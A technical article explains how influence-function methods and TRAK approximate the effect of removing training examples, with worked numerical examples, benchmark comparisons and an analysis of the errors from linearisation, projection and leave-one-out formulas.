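# How influence-function methods approximate retraining: linearisation, leave-one-out and projection, and where each fails

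## What a training example's influence is and how it is estimated

Data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's outputs depend on individual training examples. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them by fitting the function to examples such as labelled photographs or passages of text. After training, only the parameters remain, and they don't record which photographs led the network to mistake a particular dog for a fish. Data attribution tries to recover that link. People use the results to find mislabelled examples, explain errors and judge what a source of data is worth.

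Most of the methods start from a counterfactual question. Pick one training example, and pick one input whose prediction needs explaining, the query. How would the model's output on the query have come out if the example had been missing from the training data? The answer is the leave-one-out effect:

$$f_q(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f_q(\hat\theta)$$

Here $f_q(\theta)$ is the output on the query $q$ when the parameters are $\theta$. The parameters $\hat\theta$ come from training on all $n$ examples, and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ from training on all of them except example $i$. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines influence as the retrained output minus the original, so a positive score means that removing the example raises the output. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) subtracts in the opposite order, so comparing scores between the two papers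 requires flipping the sign of one set.

A training example's influence can be computed directly from the definition, but this takes a lot of computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, count $n+1$ training runs for a full set of leave-one-out effects on $n$ training examples. With 55,000 training images and ten minutes a run, that is more than a year of computing for a small model. For a large language model, most people cannot do even the second run. Training is also partly random, so a trustworthy comparison needs several runs with the example and several without it.

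The usual shortcut comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few bad observations can distort an estimate. Frank Hampel introduced the influence function in 1974, two years after Jaeckel described the same idea as the "infinitesimal jackknife". Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) trace precursors to the 1940s in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*. Koh and Liang (2017) applied the influence function to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

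### From a zero gradient to a formula

The loss of an example is a number that measures how badly the model does on it, and training adjusts the parameters to make the sum of the losses as small as possible. The gradient of a loss is a list of $d$ slopes, which measure how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian is the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the slopes change as the parameters move. When the Hessian of the total loss is large, the loss curves sharply around its minimum, so a given change in the slopes shifts the minimum only slightly. The same change shifts it much further when the Hessian is small and the loss is nearly flat there.

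Now attach a weight $w_j$ to every training example, so that training minimises $\sum_j w_j\,\ell_j(\theta)$, where $\ell_j$ is the loss of example $j$. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Removing example $i$ means setting $w_i$ to 0. At the minimum the total gradient is zero, whatever the weights are:

$$\sum_j w_j \nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta(w)) = 0$$

Each example pulls on the parameters through its own gradient, and at the minimum the pulls balance. If $w_i$ drops a little, the balance breaks and the minimum has to move to restore it. Differentiating the equation with respect to $w_i$ shows by how much. One term comes from the weight itself and one from the movement of the parameters:

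$$g_i + H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_i} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_i} = -H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the removed example's loss at the trained parameters, and $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss at the same place. Full removal changes the weight by $-1$. If the slope stayed the same all the way from 1 to 0, the parameters would move by

$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta \approx H^{-1} g_i$$

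and the chain rule turns this into a change in the prediction:

$$f_q(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f_q(\hat\theta) \approx \nabla f_q(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

This last expression is the influence estimate. Koh and Liang average the losses instead of summing them as above, which only adds a factor of $1/n$ in front.

An example scores high if the model still fits it poorly (a large $g_i$) and if its gradient lies along directions that affect the query and that the other examples constrain only weakly. Including the Hessian can change which examples count as helpful or harmful. When Koh and Liang left it out of the scores for a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image with the query's label came out as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful, merely because pixel values are never negative. With the Hessian included, many of the harmful images shared the query's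 label.

Inverting the Hessian directly takes on the order of $nd^2 + d^3$ operations. For the 7,840 parameters of a simple digit classifier, the matrix already has 61 million entries, and for a network with a million parameters it would have a trillion. Koh and Liang avoid constructing the matrix by solving for the vector $H^{-1}\nabla f_q(\hat\theta)$ with an iterative method. This method needs only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much compute as a gradient. Each query needs only one solve, because the score of each training example is then a dot product with that vector.

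### The mean of five numbers

The simplest useful example is a model with one parameter, $\theta$, that predicts the same value for each of the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20. With loss $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$ for each number $x$, the total loss is smallest at the mean, $\theta = 8$. Each loss has gradient $\theta - x$ and second derivative 1, so the Hessian of the total is 5. The gradient for the number 20 at the minimum is $8 - 20 = -12$, so the influence estimate for removing it is $-12/5 = -2.4$. The exact change is $-3$, because the mean of the other four numbers is 5.

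| Number removed | Gradient at the mean | Influence estimate | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −12 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Every estimate is four fifths of the true change because it divides by the Hessian of all five losses, which is 5. Removing a number leaves only four losses, so the correct divisor is 4. A Newton step divides by 4 because it uses the Hessian without the removed example. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that this step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is here.

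In general the estimate is $(\hat\theta - x_i)/n$ and the exact change is $(\hat\theta - x_i)/(n-1)$. The shortfall is 20 per cent with five numbers and negligible with 50,000. It can be much larger when a group is removed. Because the expansion is linear in the weights, the estimate for a group is the sum of the individual estimates. For $s$ numbers, that sum still has $n$ in the denominator, while the exact change has $n-s$. The estimate for removing half the list is therefore half the true change, however long the list is.

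### What the derivation assumes

Differentiating $\hat\theta(w)$ requires a single minimum that moves smoothly as the weights change. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) give the conditions for this in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*: smooth losses and an invertible Hessian with no eigenvalue close to zero, which guarantees that the solution is unique. The argument also sets the total gradient to zero at $\hat\theta$, so training must have reached the minimum. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, meets all these conditions when its loss includes a penalty on large parameters. Koh and Liang tested such a model on the 55,000 digits, retraining without each of the 500 images that had the largest scores for one query, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. A deep network usually has many minima, and training usually stops before reaching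 any of them.

The remaining assumption is that the change is small, since the formula uses the slope at weight 1 to estimate the effect of reducing the weight to 0. Giordano and colleagues bound the resulting error in the parameters by a constant times $\delta^2$, where $\delta$ measures how much the reweighting can change the average gradient and the average Hessian. For a fixed number of removed examples with bounded gradients, $\delta$ is of order $1/n$ and the error is of order $1/n^2$. The same rates hold for the mean, where the effect of one number is of order $1/n$ and the gap between estimate and truth is $(\hat\theta - x_i)/(n(n-1))$.

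### Two expansions that are easy to confuse

The influence function is an expansion in the data weights. It treats the trained model's output as a function of $w$ and replaces that curve by its tangent at the point where all weights are 1. Linearisation is an expansion in the parameters. It replaces the network itself by its tangent at the trained weights:

$$f_q(\theta) \approx f_q(\hat\theta) + \nabla f_q(\hat\theta)^{\top}(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

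Linearising a network does not by itself eliminate retraining. The linear version can still be refitted exactly, once for each removed example, and Tong and colleagues define their linearised influence this way to isolate the error.

To see the difference, suppose the five numbers are measurements in metres of the side of a square plot, and the query asks for its area. The trained model gives a side of 8 and an area of 64. Without the measurement of 20, the side is 5 and the area 25, so the leave-one-out effect is $-39$. Linearisation replaces the area by its tangent at a side of 8, which has a slope of 16 square metres per metre. An exact refit still changes the side by $-3$, so the predicted effect is $16 \times (-3) = -48$. The influence function changes the side by $-2.4$ and predicts $16 \times (-2.4) = -38.4$. This is close to $-39$ by luck, because the tangent overestimates the change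 in area while the outdated Hessian underestimates the change in the side. Both calculations use the slope of the area at 8 metres, which is probably one reason people confuse them.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, use "linearization error" for the error of expanding in the weight of the removed example. But they measure it with a linearised objective that also replaces the network with its tangent and the loss with a quadratic, so their figure includes the error from both expansions.

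The error from linearising the network and the error from linearising in the data weights can each occur without the other. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the derivative with respect to the data weights by differentiating through the training run, without linearising the network. Their predictions are nearly perfect when they drop 1 per cent of the data at random but worse when they drop 20 per cent, which they attribute to curvature in the space of data weights. Conversely, refitting a linearised model exactly introduces no error from the data weights. The two errors therefore need different remedies, and using a network that behaves more linearly in its parameters will not fix an estimate that fails because too much data has been removed.

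### Size, ranking and separation

The direct way to test influence estimates is to remove a sample of examples one at a time, retrain after each removal, and compute the correlation between the predicted and actual changes, called the leave-one-out correlation. It is reported either as Pearson's coefficient, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, or as Spearman's, which uses only their rank order. The two can differ widely. For VGG13, an image network that Bae and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, influence estimates correlated with retraining from scratch at 0.45 by Pearson's measure and −0.07 by Spearman's. Koh and Liang reported a Pearson correlation of 0.86 for a small convolutional network, but they tested the hundred examples with the largest predicted effects and resumed training from the existing parameters. Both choices probably raised the correlation.

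Removing single examples is an awkward way to test attribution scores on a large model, because each removal requires a training run and changes the output very little. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests predictions for removing many examples at once. To compute it, one draws random, equally sized subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records each model's output on the query. One then predicts those outputs from the attribution scores alone, by adding the estimated effects of all the left-out examples to the original output. (Park and colleagues instead sum the scores of the examples that stay in, which with their sign convention ranks the subsets in the same order.) The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. Between 100 and 500 models usually suffice, and the same models can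 be reused for every query and attribution method.

The LDS compares subsets, not single examples, and as a rank correlation it ignores scale. Multiplying every attribution score by a thousand doesn't change it. In the five-number example, if every subset leaves out two numbers, each estimate is exactly 60 per cent of the true change, but the LDS is a perfect 1. Estimates for real networks can also have large scale errors that the LDS doesn't reveal. Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC (an influence-function method with a structured approximation to the Hessian) against true losses. The predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude, so they had to rescale them to fit on the same axes.

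The best evidence that influence functions can rank effects well while getting their sizes wrong comes from *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019). They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, built 1,700 groups of training examples for each, ranging from 0.25 to 25 per cent of the data, and retrained without each group. To make the test hard, they chose coherent groups, such as examples that share a feature or that all shift the result for one query in the same direction. Predicted and actual effects still had Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often far off, and mostly too small. They also measured the change in a classifier's raw score, which is linear in the parameters. Linearising the model adds no error for that quantity, so the whole error came from linearising in the data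 weights. Rubinstein and Hopkins report more generally that influence functions tend to get the qualitative picture right but underestimate the effect of removal, especially when the number of parameters is large.

Estimates that get the size of effects wrong still rank them correctly as long as the error multiplies all the effects by roughly the same factor. Koh and colleagues proved that this factor stays within bounds in restricted settings, such as when a group consists of copies of one example, and they constructed counterexamples for the general case. The ranking also fails in the example of the five numbers. Removing 20 gives an estimate of $-2.4$, against a true change of $-3$. Removing 6 and 20 together gives an estimate of $-2.0$, against a true change of about $-3.3$. The estimates wrongly rank the first removal as larger, because they fall short by more for a group of two than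 for a single number. The LDS cannot detect this error, since all its subsets have the same size. The high correlations on real data are therefore an empirical finding about those datasets and are not guaranteed in general.

Separation is a weaker requirement than ranking. Examples closely related to the query must score clearly higher, in absolute value, than unrelated ones, but the order within each group can be wrong. Tong and colleagues compared two extremes, a training example scored against itself as the query and a training example scored against an independent query. In their theory, the linearisation error is of the same order of magnitude as the effect being estimated. In a three-class simulation, the linearised scores were roughly 60 to 80 per cent too high at the upper end of both groups and at the lower end of the related group. The groups still stayed separate, with the 5th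 percentile of the related group at 1.7 times the 95th percentile of the unrelated group for the true effects and 1.5 times for the linearised scores.

A rough estimate of influence is enough for some purposes. Koh and Liang removed most of the children from a training set of hospital records, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted after discharge. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. When they picked one of these misclassified children as the query, the four training children each had an influence score 30 to 40 times that of the next most influential patient. They would still have stood out if the scores had been wrong by a factor of two, but an error of that size would matter a good deal to someone estimating how much the predicted risk would change if those four records were removed.

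## How TRAK turns a trained network into a small regression

TRAK estimates influence in networks with millions of parameters. It replaces the network with a logistic regression on a few thousand features, because Pregibon's 1981 leave-one-out formula for logistic regression takes little compute. The name is short for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel", where the after kernel is the table of dot products between the examples' gradients after training.

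### From network to regression

TRAK needs a single number per example to explain. For a classifier, Park and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class,

$$f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to an output of 0, and 0.99 to about 4.6. The standard training loss, $-\log p$, equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is the loss of a logistic regression with one yes-or-no outcome: whether the model gets this example right. A problem with many classes therefore becomes a single two-class problem. The alternative they considered splits $c$ classes into $c^2$ two-class problems, or a million for the 1,000 classes of the photograph collection ImageNet.

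Park and colleagues chose the log-odds as a compromise. They want the linear approximation to cover as much of the model as possible, but the loss curves too strongly to be a good output to linearise. The log-odds still have some curvature. Even in a classifier whose raw class scores are linear in the parameters, the log-odds are nonlinear once there are three or more classes. Tong and colleagues use such a classifier for their main simulation.

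Next, TRAK computes the gradient $\nabla f_i$ of each training example's output at the trained weights $\hat\theta$ and replaces the network by its tangent there:

$$f_i(\theta) \approx \nabla f_i^{\top}\theta + b_i, \qquad b_i = f_i(\hat\theta) - \nabla f_i^{\top}\hat\theta$$

This is a logistic regression with the $d$ entries of $\nabla f_i$ as features and $b_i$ as a fixed offset. The loss gradient $g_i$ in the influence formula equals $\ell_i'\,\nabla f_i$, where $\ell_i'$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. For the log-odds, $\ell_i' = -(1-p_i)$, so examples that the model already gets right with confidence have little effect on the parameters.

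On the full training set, the regression and the network have the same outputs and gradients at $\hat\theta$, so if the total gradient is zero for one, it is zero for the other. Because the regression's loss is convex, $\hat\theta$ is then a minimum of that loss. The two models differ only once removing an example moves the parameters. Refitting the regression without that example is a convex problem that requires the gradients and offsets but no further training of the network.

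### Shortening the gradients

The regression still has as many features as the network has parameters. With 50,000 examples, 10 million parameters and four bytes per number, the gradients alone fill 2 terabytes. TRAK multiplies each one by a random matrix $P$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution:

$$\phi_i = P^{\top}\nabla f_i$$

| | Full gradients ($d$ = 10,000,000) | Projected gradients ($k$ = 4,000) |
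|---|---|---|
| 50,000 gradients | 500 billion numbers, 2 TB | 200 million numbers, 0.8 GB |
| Matrix to invert | 100 trillion numbers, 400 TB | 16 million numbers, 64 MB |

The larger matrix would have no inverse in any case. It is a sum of 50,000 terms, one per example, so it has curvature in at most 50,000 of its 10 million directions. With 4,000 features, there are more examples than directions, and the inverse normally exists. TRAK can therefore do without damping, the multiple of the identity that other influence methods add to their Hessian before inverting it.

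The random matrix would itself take up 160 gigabytes in this example. Park and colleagues avoid storing it by generating its entries as needed, and report that their code ran more than 200 times faster than code that builds the matrix block by block.

The TRAK paper justifies the projection with a 1984 result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss, which shows that multiplying vectors by a suitably scaled random matrix roughly preserves their dot products with high probability. If a linearised model learns by gradient descent in tiny steps, its outputs depend on the gradients only through those dot products, so the shortened gradients should lead to nearly the same model. But computing the TRAK score also requires inverting a matrix built from the shortened gradients, which can amplify small errors in the dot products.

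### The score and its simplified form

Let $\Phi$ be the table of projected gradients, with one row per training example, and let $\phi_q$ be the projected gradient of the query. Let $\ell_i''$ be the second derivative of example $i$'s loss with respect to its output, which for the log-odds is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and let $R$ be the diagonal matrix of these numbers. With the sign convention of Tong and colleagues, the full score for removing example $i$ is

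$$\frac{\ell_i'\;\phi_q^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i}{1-\ell_i''\;\phi_i^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i}$$

The numerator is the influence estimate with shortened gradients and with a projected Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. The Gauss-Newton matrix includes the curvature of the loss but not that of the network, which the tangent approximation has already removed. In the denominator, the term after the minus sign is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example determines its own fitted value. For the mean of five numbers, every leverage is 1/5, and dividing the estimate of $-2.4$ by $1 - 1/5$ gives the exact change of $-3$. TRAK uses the same matrix inverse for every training example and query, so it doesn't need to refit the regression 50,000 times.

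In practice, TRAK omits both $R$ and the denominator:

$$\ell_i'\;\phi_q^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i$$

Park and colleagues chose this form after tests on CIFAR-2, a set of small photographs of cats and dogs, in which they included or left out the terms and set $k$ to 2,000.

| Version of the score | LDS |
|---|---|
| Simplified form | 0.499 |
| With the denominator | 0.499 |
| With the denominator and $R$ | 0.430 |
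| With $R$ only | 0.403 |
| Simplified form without $\ell_i'$ | 0.391 |
| Simplified form without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The inverse matrix matters most. Without it, TRAK is little more than a measure of how similar two gradients are. The denominator has no significant effect, which is unsurprising because the leverages of all the examples add up to $k$. With 4,000 features and 50,000 examples, they average 0.08, so a typical denominator is close to 1. In theory $R$ belongs in the formula, but including it makes the predictions worse, and the reason is unclear. Tong and colleagues say the simplification makes no significant difference, which is true of the denominator but understates the effect of $R$. Their theorems concern the full formula, so strictly they don't cover the version of TRAK used in the 2023 benchmarks.

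Omitting $R$ also changes the scale of the scores. If the model gave every training example a probability of 0.99, each entry of $R$ would be about 0.01, and omitting $R$ would shrink every numerator a hundredfold. This change in scale does not affect the LDS, but it could explain part of the order-of-magnitude error that Ilyas and Engstrom found in TRAK's predictions.

### Averaging and thresholding

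Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can disagree about a query, and no training example explains that disagreement. TRAK therefore averages over $M$ networks, each trained on a different random subset of the data, usually half of it. Park and colleagues explain that the resulting score approximates an example's effect across many random training subsets, which may differ from its effect on one model trained on all the data. They also let each network score examples outside its own subset. The formula does not strictly cover those examples, but including them gave marginally better results.

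TRAK averages the factor $\ell_i'$ and the rest of the score separately across networks, then multiplies the two averages. On CIFAR-2, this gave an LDS of 0.499, compared with 0.416 for averaging the finished scores and 0.096 for a single network. Averaging the two parts separately introduces a bias that adding more networks doesn't remove.

Training a hundred networks takes a lot of computation, and Park and colleagues reduced this by taking several snapshots from each training run or by stopping training early. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a hundred separately trained networks gave an LDS of 0.355, while a hundred snapshots from the training runs of just five networks gave 0.329. In a separate test with a smaller $k$, stopping after 10 passes through the data instead of 25 lowered the score from 0.308 to 0.265. TRAK's derivation assumes a network at the minimum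 of its loss, but the score falls surprisingly little for networks that are some way from it.

The last step is soft thresholding, which moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to exactly zero. The idea is that each prediction depends on only a few training examples, so most small scores are noise. Thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class problems. For ImageNet, Park and colleagues kept 1,000 scores per query.

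### The 2023 benchmarks

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on ResNet image networks and on BERT-base, an early language model that they fine-tuned on QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. To compute the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of each training set, trained five models on each half and averaged the five outputs to reduce noise.

The TRAK paper compares TRAK with three kinds of method. TracIn, from 2020, adds up dot products of loss gradients at several points during training, without inverting a matrix. The second is Koh and Liang's influence function. Datamodels, from 2022, require training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data, then fitting a regression that predicts a network's output from which examples were in its subset. The table gives the LDS for each method, with minutes of computing on one A100 graphics processor in brackets.

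| Dataset and model | TRAK | TracIn | Influence function | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, ResNet-9 | 0.203 (3) | 0.056 (100) | not reported | 0.162 (500) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (60) | 0.037 (20,000) | 0.199 (2,500) |
| QNLI, BERT-base | 0.416 (640) | 0.077 (284) | 0.114 (18,000) | 0.344 (176,000) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.188 (2,920) | 0.008 (76) | 0.037 (over 100,000) | 0.145 (525,000) |

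In their conference slides, Park and colleagues summarised the results as "100x faster" and "10x more predictive". The speed comparison is with datamodels, which took 125 to 275 times as long as TRAK in these runs and still scored lower, although they score higher than TRAK when given enough computing time. The accuracy comparison is with the cheaper methods, and the gain in this table is less than tenfold. TRAK scored 3.6 to 5.1 times as high as the better of TracIn and the influence function. It scores higher with more networks, reaching 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI with a hundred.

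The comparison with influence functions is also uneven, because Park and colleagues applied them only to the last layer of each network. With more layers, the iterative solver diverged or ran out of memory. When they restricted TRAK to the last layer as well, its LDS on QNLI fell from 0.589 to 0.195, about the same as the influence function's 0.19. Much of TRAK's advantage therefore seems to come from using the gradients of the whole network, which the projection makes practical.

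An LDS of 0.188 on ImageNet is a weak correlation, but the highest-scoring examples can still matter a lot. Park and colleagues trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and removed the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores for a given image and caption. After retraining, a rescaled measure of similarity between that image and caption fell by 0.36. It fell by 0.04 when they instead removed 400 pairs chosen by TracIn, and by 0.11 when they removed the pairs that CLIP itself rated most similar.

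### Four quantities and three errors

TRAK's score can differ from the true effect for several reasons at once, and comparing only the two does not separate these reasons. Tong and colleagues add two intermediate quantities between the score and the true effect. In the table, $\tilde\theta_{-i}$ is the parameters of the linearised model after an exact refit without example $i$.

| Quantity | How to obtain it | Formula |
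|---|---|---|
| True effect | Retrain the network without the example | $f_q(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f_q(\hat\theta)$ |
| Linearised effect | Refit the regression on full gradients without the example | $\nabla f_q^{\top}(\tilde\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta)$ |
| ALO score | Replace the refit by the leave-one-out formula | The full score with $\nabla f$ in place of $\phi$ |
| Projected score | Apply the same formula to shortened gradients | The full score as given above |

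The linearisation error is the difference between the linearised effect and the true effect. The approximate leave-one-out (ALO) error is the difference between the formula's result and the exact refit. The projection error is the difference between the scores from shortened gradients and those from full gradients. TRAK projects the gradients before it applies the formula, but the chain reverses these steps so that each error has a single cause.

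The three differences add up to the total error, and they can cancel. In the three-class simulation, linearisation made the effects too large and projection shrank them, so a projected score can be close to the true effect even when both approximations are poor. Averaging and thresholding are not part of this chain of approximations.

### What the theory assumes

The main theorems of Tong and colleagues apply when the model has fewer parameters than training examples. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, and Park and colleagues trained it on 50,000 examples, so the benchmarks are far outside this range. For larger models, Tong and colleagues sketch a version with a penalty on large parameters, which makes the matrices invertible, but describe that analysis as preliminary.

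They also assume that the average Hessian is well-conditioned, meaning that its largest and smallest eigenvalues stay within a constant factor of each other, both at the trained parameters and on the way to the retrained ones. In deep networks, however, the loss usually curves steeply in a few directions and is almost flat in most. Another assumption is that the loss curves by at least a fixed amount at every example. The curvature with respect to the log-odds is $p(1-p)$, which drops to about 0.001 when the model is 99.9 per cent sure of the right label, as networks often are on their training data.

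The remaining assumption about the data is that the labels are random draws from the model with some true parameter vector $\theta^*$, so the model has the right form and training only has to find the parameters. Tong and colleagues verify that linear models and networks with one hidden layer meet the conditions on the model. They also found qualitatively similar behaviour in experiments on CIFAR-10, whose labels come from people.

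Their two extreme cases are a query identical to the removed example and a query independent of the whole training set. The expected effect is larger in the first case because the query's gradient aligns with that of the removed example. Under the assumptions, the total curvature in every direction is of order $n/\|\theta^*\|^2$, where $\|\theta^*\|$ is the length of the true parameter vector, so multiplying a gradient by the inverse curvature scales it by about $\|\theta^*\|^2/n$. If the query is the removed example, the two gradients point the same way and have length of order 1, so the effect is of order $\|\theta^*\|^2/n$. If the query is independent, its gradient has a component of only about $1/\|\theta^*\|$ along any given direction, so the effect is at most of order $\|\theta^*\|/n$, ignoring slowly growing factors.

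The two cases differ by a factor of $\|\theta^*\|$, which the theory takes to be large. In the 200-parameter simulation, the 95th percentile of the true effects was about nine times as high for identical queries as for independent ones. The lower bound for identical queries also assumes that no training example has a loss slope close to zero. Examples that a network has fitted almost perfectly violate this assumption, and removing one may have little effect even when it is its own query.

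Most practical queries, such as a new photograph that resembles several training images, fall between the extremes. For these, Tong and colleagues find that a correlation of $\alpha$ between the inputs of the query and the training example multiplies both the effect and the errors by about $\alpha$. This holds only while the reduced effect stays at or above the level for independent queries. Below that level, the resemblance is too weak to distinguish the example from an unrelated one using the theory.

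## Linearisation: replacing the network by its tangent

TRAK's first approximation replaces the network by its tangent at the trained weights. The linearised effect of removing one example can be 40 per cent too large, or several times too large, however big the training set is, because the tangent model lacks part of the Hessian. This error remains even though removing one example out of $n$ moves the parameters by an amount of order $1/n$, and a smooth function stays close to its tangent over such a short distance.

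### The missing part of the Hessian

Differentiating an example's loss gradient, $\ell_j'\,\nabla f_j$, with the product rule gives one term from the change in the loss slope $\ell_j'$ and another from the change in the output's gradient $\nabla f_j$. Summed over the training set, they make up the Hessian:

$$H = \underbrace{\sum_j \ell_j''\,\nabla f_j\,\nabla f_j^{\top}}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \ell_j'\,\nabla^2 f_j}_{C}$$

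$G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. $C$ is the sum of the curvatures of the model's outputs, $\nabla^2 f_j$, each multiplied by the slope of that example's loss. In the tangent model every output is linear in the parameters, so each $\nabla^2 f_j$ is zero and $C$ is zero.

When example $i$ is missing, the network's minimum moves by about $H^{-1}g_i$ and the tangent model's minimum by about $G^{-1}g_i$. The difference between the two is

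$$G^{-1}g_i - H^{-1}g_i = H^{-1}\,C\,G^{-1}g_i$$

$H$, $G$ and $C$ are all sums over the training set and normally grow in proportion to $n$. The difference therefore shrinks like $1/n$, but so does the effect itself, so the relative error does not change.

The argument about short distances holds for the query, because replacing $f_q$ by its tangent causes an error of order $1/n^2$, negligible next to an effect of order $1/n$. It fails for the refit. When the parameters move by $\Delta\theta$, the curvature of the outputs changes the gradient of each remaining example $j$ by $\ell_j'\,\nabla^2 f_j\,\Delta\theta$. Each change is only of order $1/n$, but there are $n-1$ of them, and their sum can be as large as $g_i$, the gradient whose removal caused the parameters to move.

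### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter $b$ and is trained on 100 copies each of two points. Its output is $b$ for the first point, which has a target of 3, and $b^2$ for the second, which has a target of 0. The loss is half the squared error. The total gradient is zero when $(b-3) + 2b^3 = 0$, which happens at $b = 1$.

At that minimum both outputs equal 1, so the loss slopes are $-2$ for the first kind and $1$ for the second. The output gradients are 1 and 2, so each pair of points adds $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ to $G$. Only the second output has curvature, equal to 2, so each pair adds $1 \times 2 = 2$ to $C$. With 100 pairs the Hessian is 700 and the Gauss-Newton matrix is 500. Removing one copy of the first point removes its contribution of $-2$ to the total loss gradient, which should move $b$ by about $-2/700$ in the real model and $-2/500$ in the linearised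 one. Solving both problems exactly confirms this.

| Copies of each point | Change in $b$, real model | Change in $b$, linearised model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.0297 | −0.0408 | 1.37 |
| 100 | −0.00287 | −0.00401 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | −0.000286 | −0.000400 | 1.40 |

Each tenfold increase in the data shrinks both changes about tenfold, and their ratio settles at 7 to 5. The tangent is extremely accurate over this distance. With 100 copies, the second output after the real change differs from its tangent by about eight millionths. Comparing the outputs directly with the tangent would therefore show almost no error, even though the removal effect is 40 per cent too large.

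Smaller loss slopes reduce the error. With targets of 1.2 and 0.9, the minimum is still at $b = 1$, but the slopes are ten times smaller. Each pair then adds 0.2 to $C$ and still adds 5 to $G$, so the linearised effect is only 4 per cent too large. The linearised effect can also be too small. With targets of 0.5 and 1.25, the second output lies below its target, so $C$ is negative and the linearised model moves $b$ by 10 per cent too little.

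With one parameter, the error multiplies every effect by nearly the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With more parameters, the factor depends on the direction in which the parameters move. Suppose the model has a second parameter that enters its outputs only linearly, and that removing some other example moves this parameter by −0.0035. For a query whose output is the sum of the two parameters, that example has a true effect of −0.0035, which is larger than the earlier example's −0.0029. Linearisation keeps the −0.0035 but changes the −0.0029 to −0.0040, which reverses their order.

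### Softmax regression under the log-odds output

Whether $C$ is negligible relative to $G$ depends on the size of the loss's slope relative to its curvature, since $C$ contains $\ell_j'$ where $G$ contains $\ell_j''$. For the squared loss, $\ell_j''$ is always 1, so a close fit makes $C$ small. For TRAK's log-odds output, $\ell_j' = -(1-p_j)$ and $\ell_j'' = p_j(1-p_j)$. The ratio of their sizes is $1/p_j$, which is never below 1 and reaches 100 when the model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01. Both quantities shrink to zero as the model becomes confident, so fitting the training set well does not make $C$ negligible relative to $G$. With log-odds, the tangent is therefore a good substitute for the network only if the network's outputs curve little.

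Softmax regression shows how much this can matter even in a very simple model. It computes one score per class, each linear in the parameters, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Its training loss is convex. For an example whose correct class is A, out of three classes, the log-odds are

$$f = s_A - \log\left(e^{s_B} + e^{s_C}\right)$$

where $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_C$ are the scores. The second term is curved. Suppose the scores are equal and the parameters change so that $s_B$ rises by $t$ and $s_C$ falls by $t$. The log-odds then drop by about $t^2/2$, and the loss rises. The slope at $t = 0$ is zero, however, so the tangent model has no change in the output at all. In the real model this example resists the movement, with a curvature of 2/3, while in the tangent model it offers no resistance. Only examples from classes B and C hold the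 parameters in place along that direction.

If the model assigns equal probability to all $c$ classes for every input, and the labels are equally frequent, then $G$ is exactly $1/(c-1)$ times $H$. Linearised effects are therefore twice the true ones with three classes and nine times with ten, whatever the size of the training set. Less even probabilities change this factor, but in softmax regression leaving out $C$ always overstates an example's effect on its own prediction. This is because the log-odds always curve downwards and $\ell_j'$ is always negative, so $C$ can only add curvature. The inflated linearised scores in the three-class simulation of Tong and colleagues are consistent with this.

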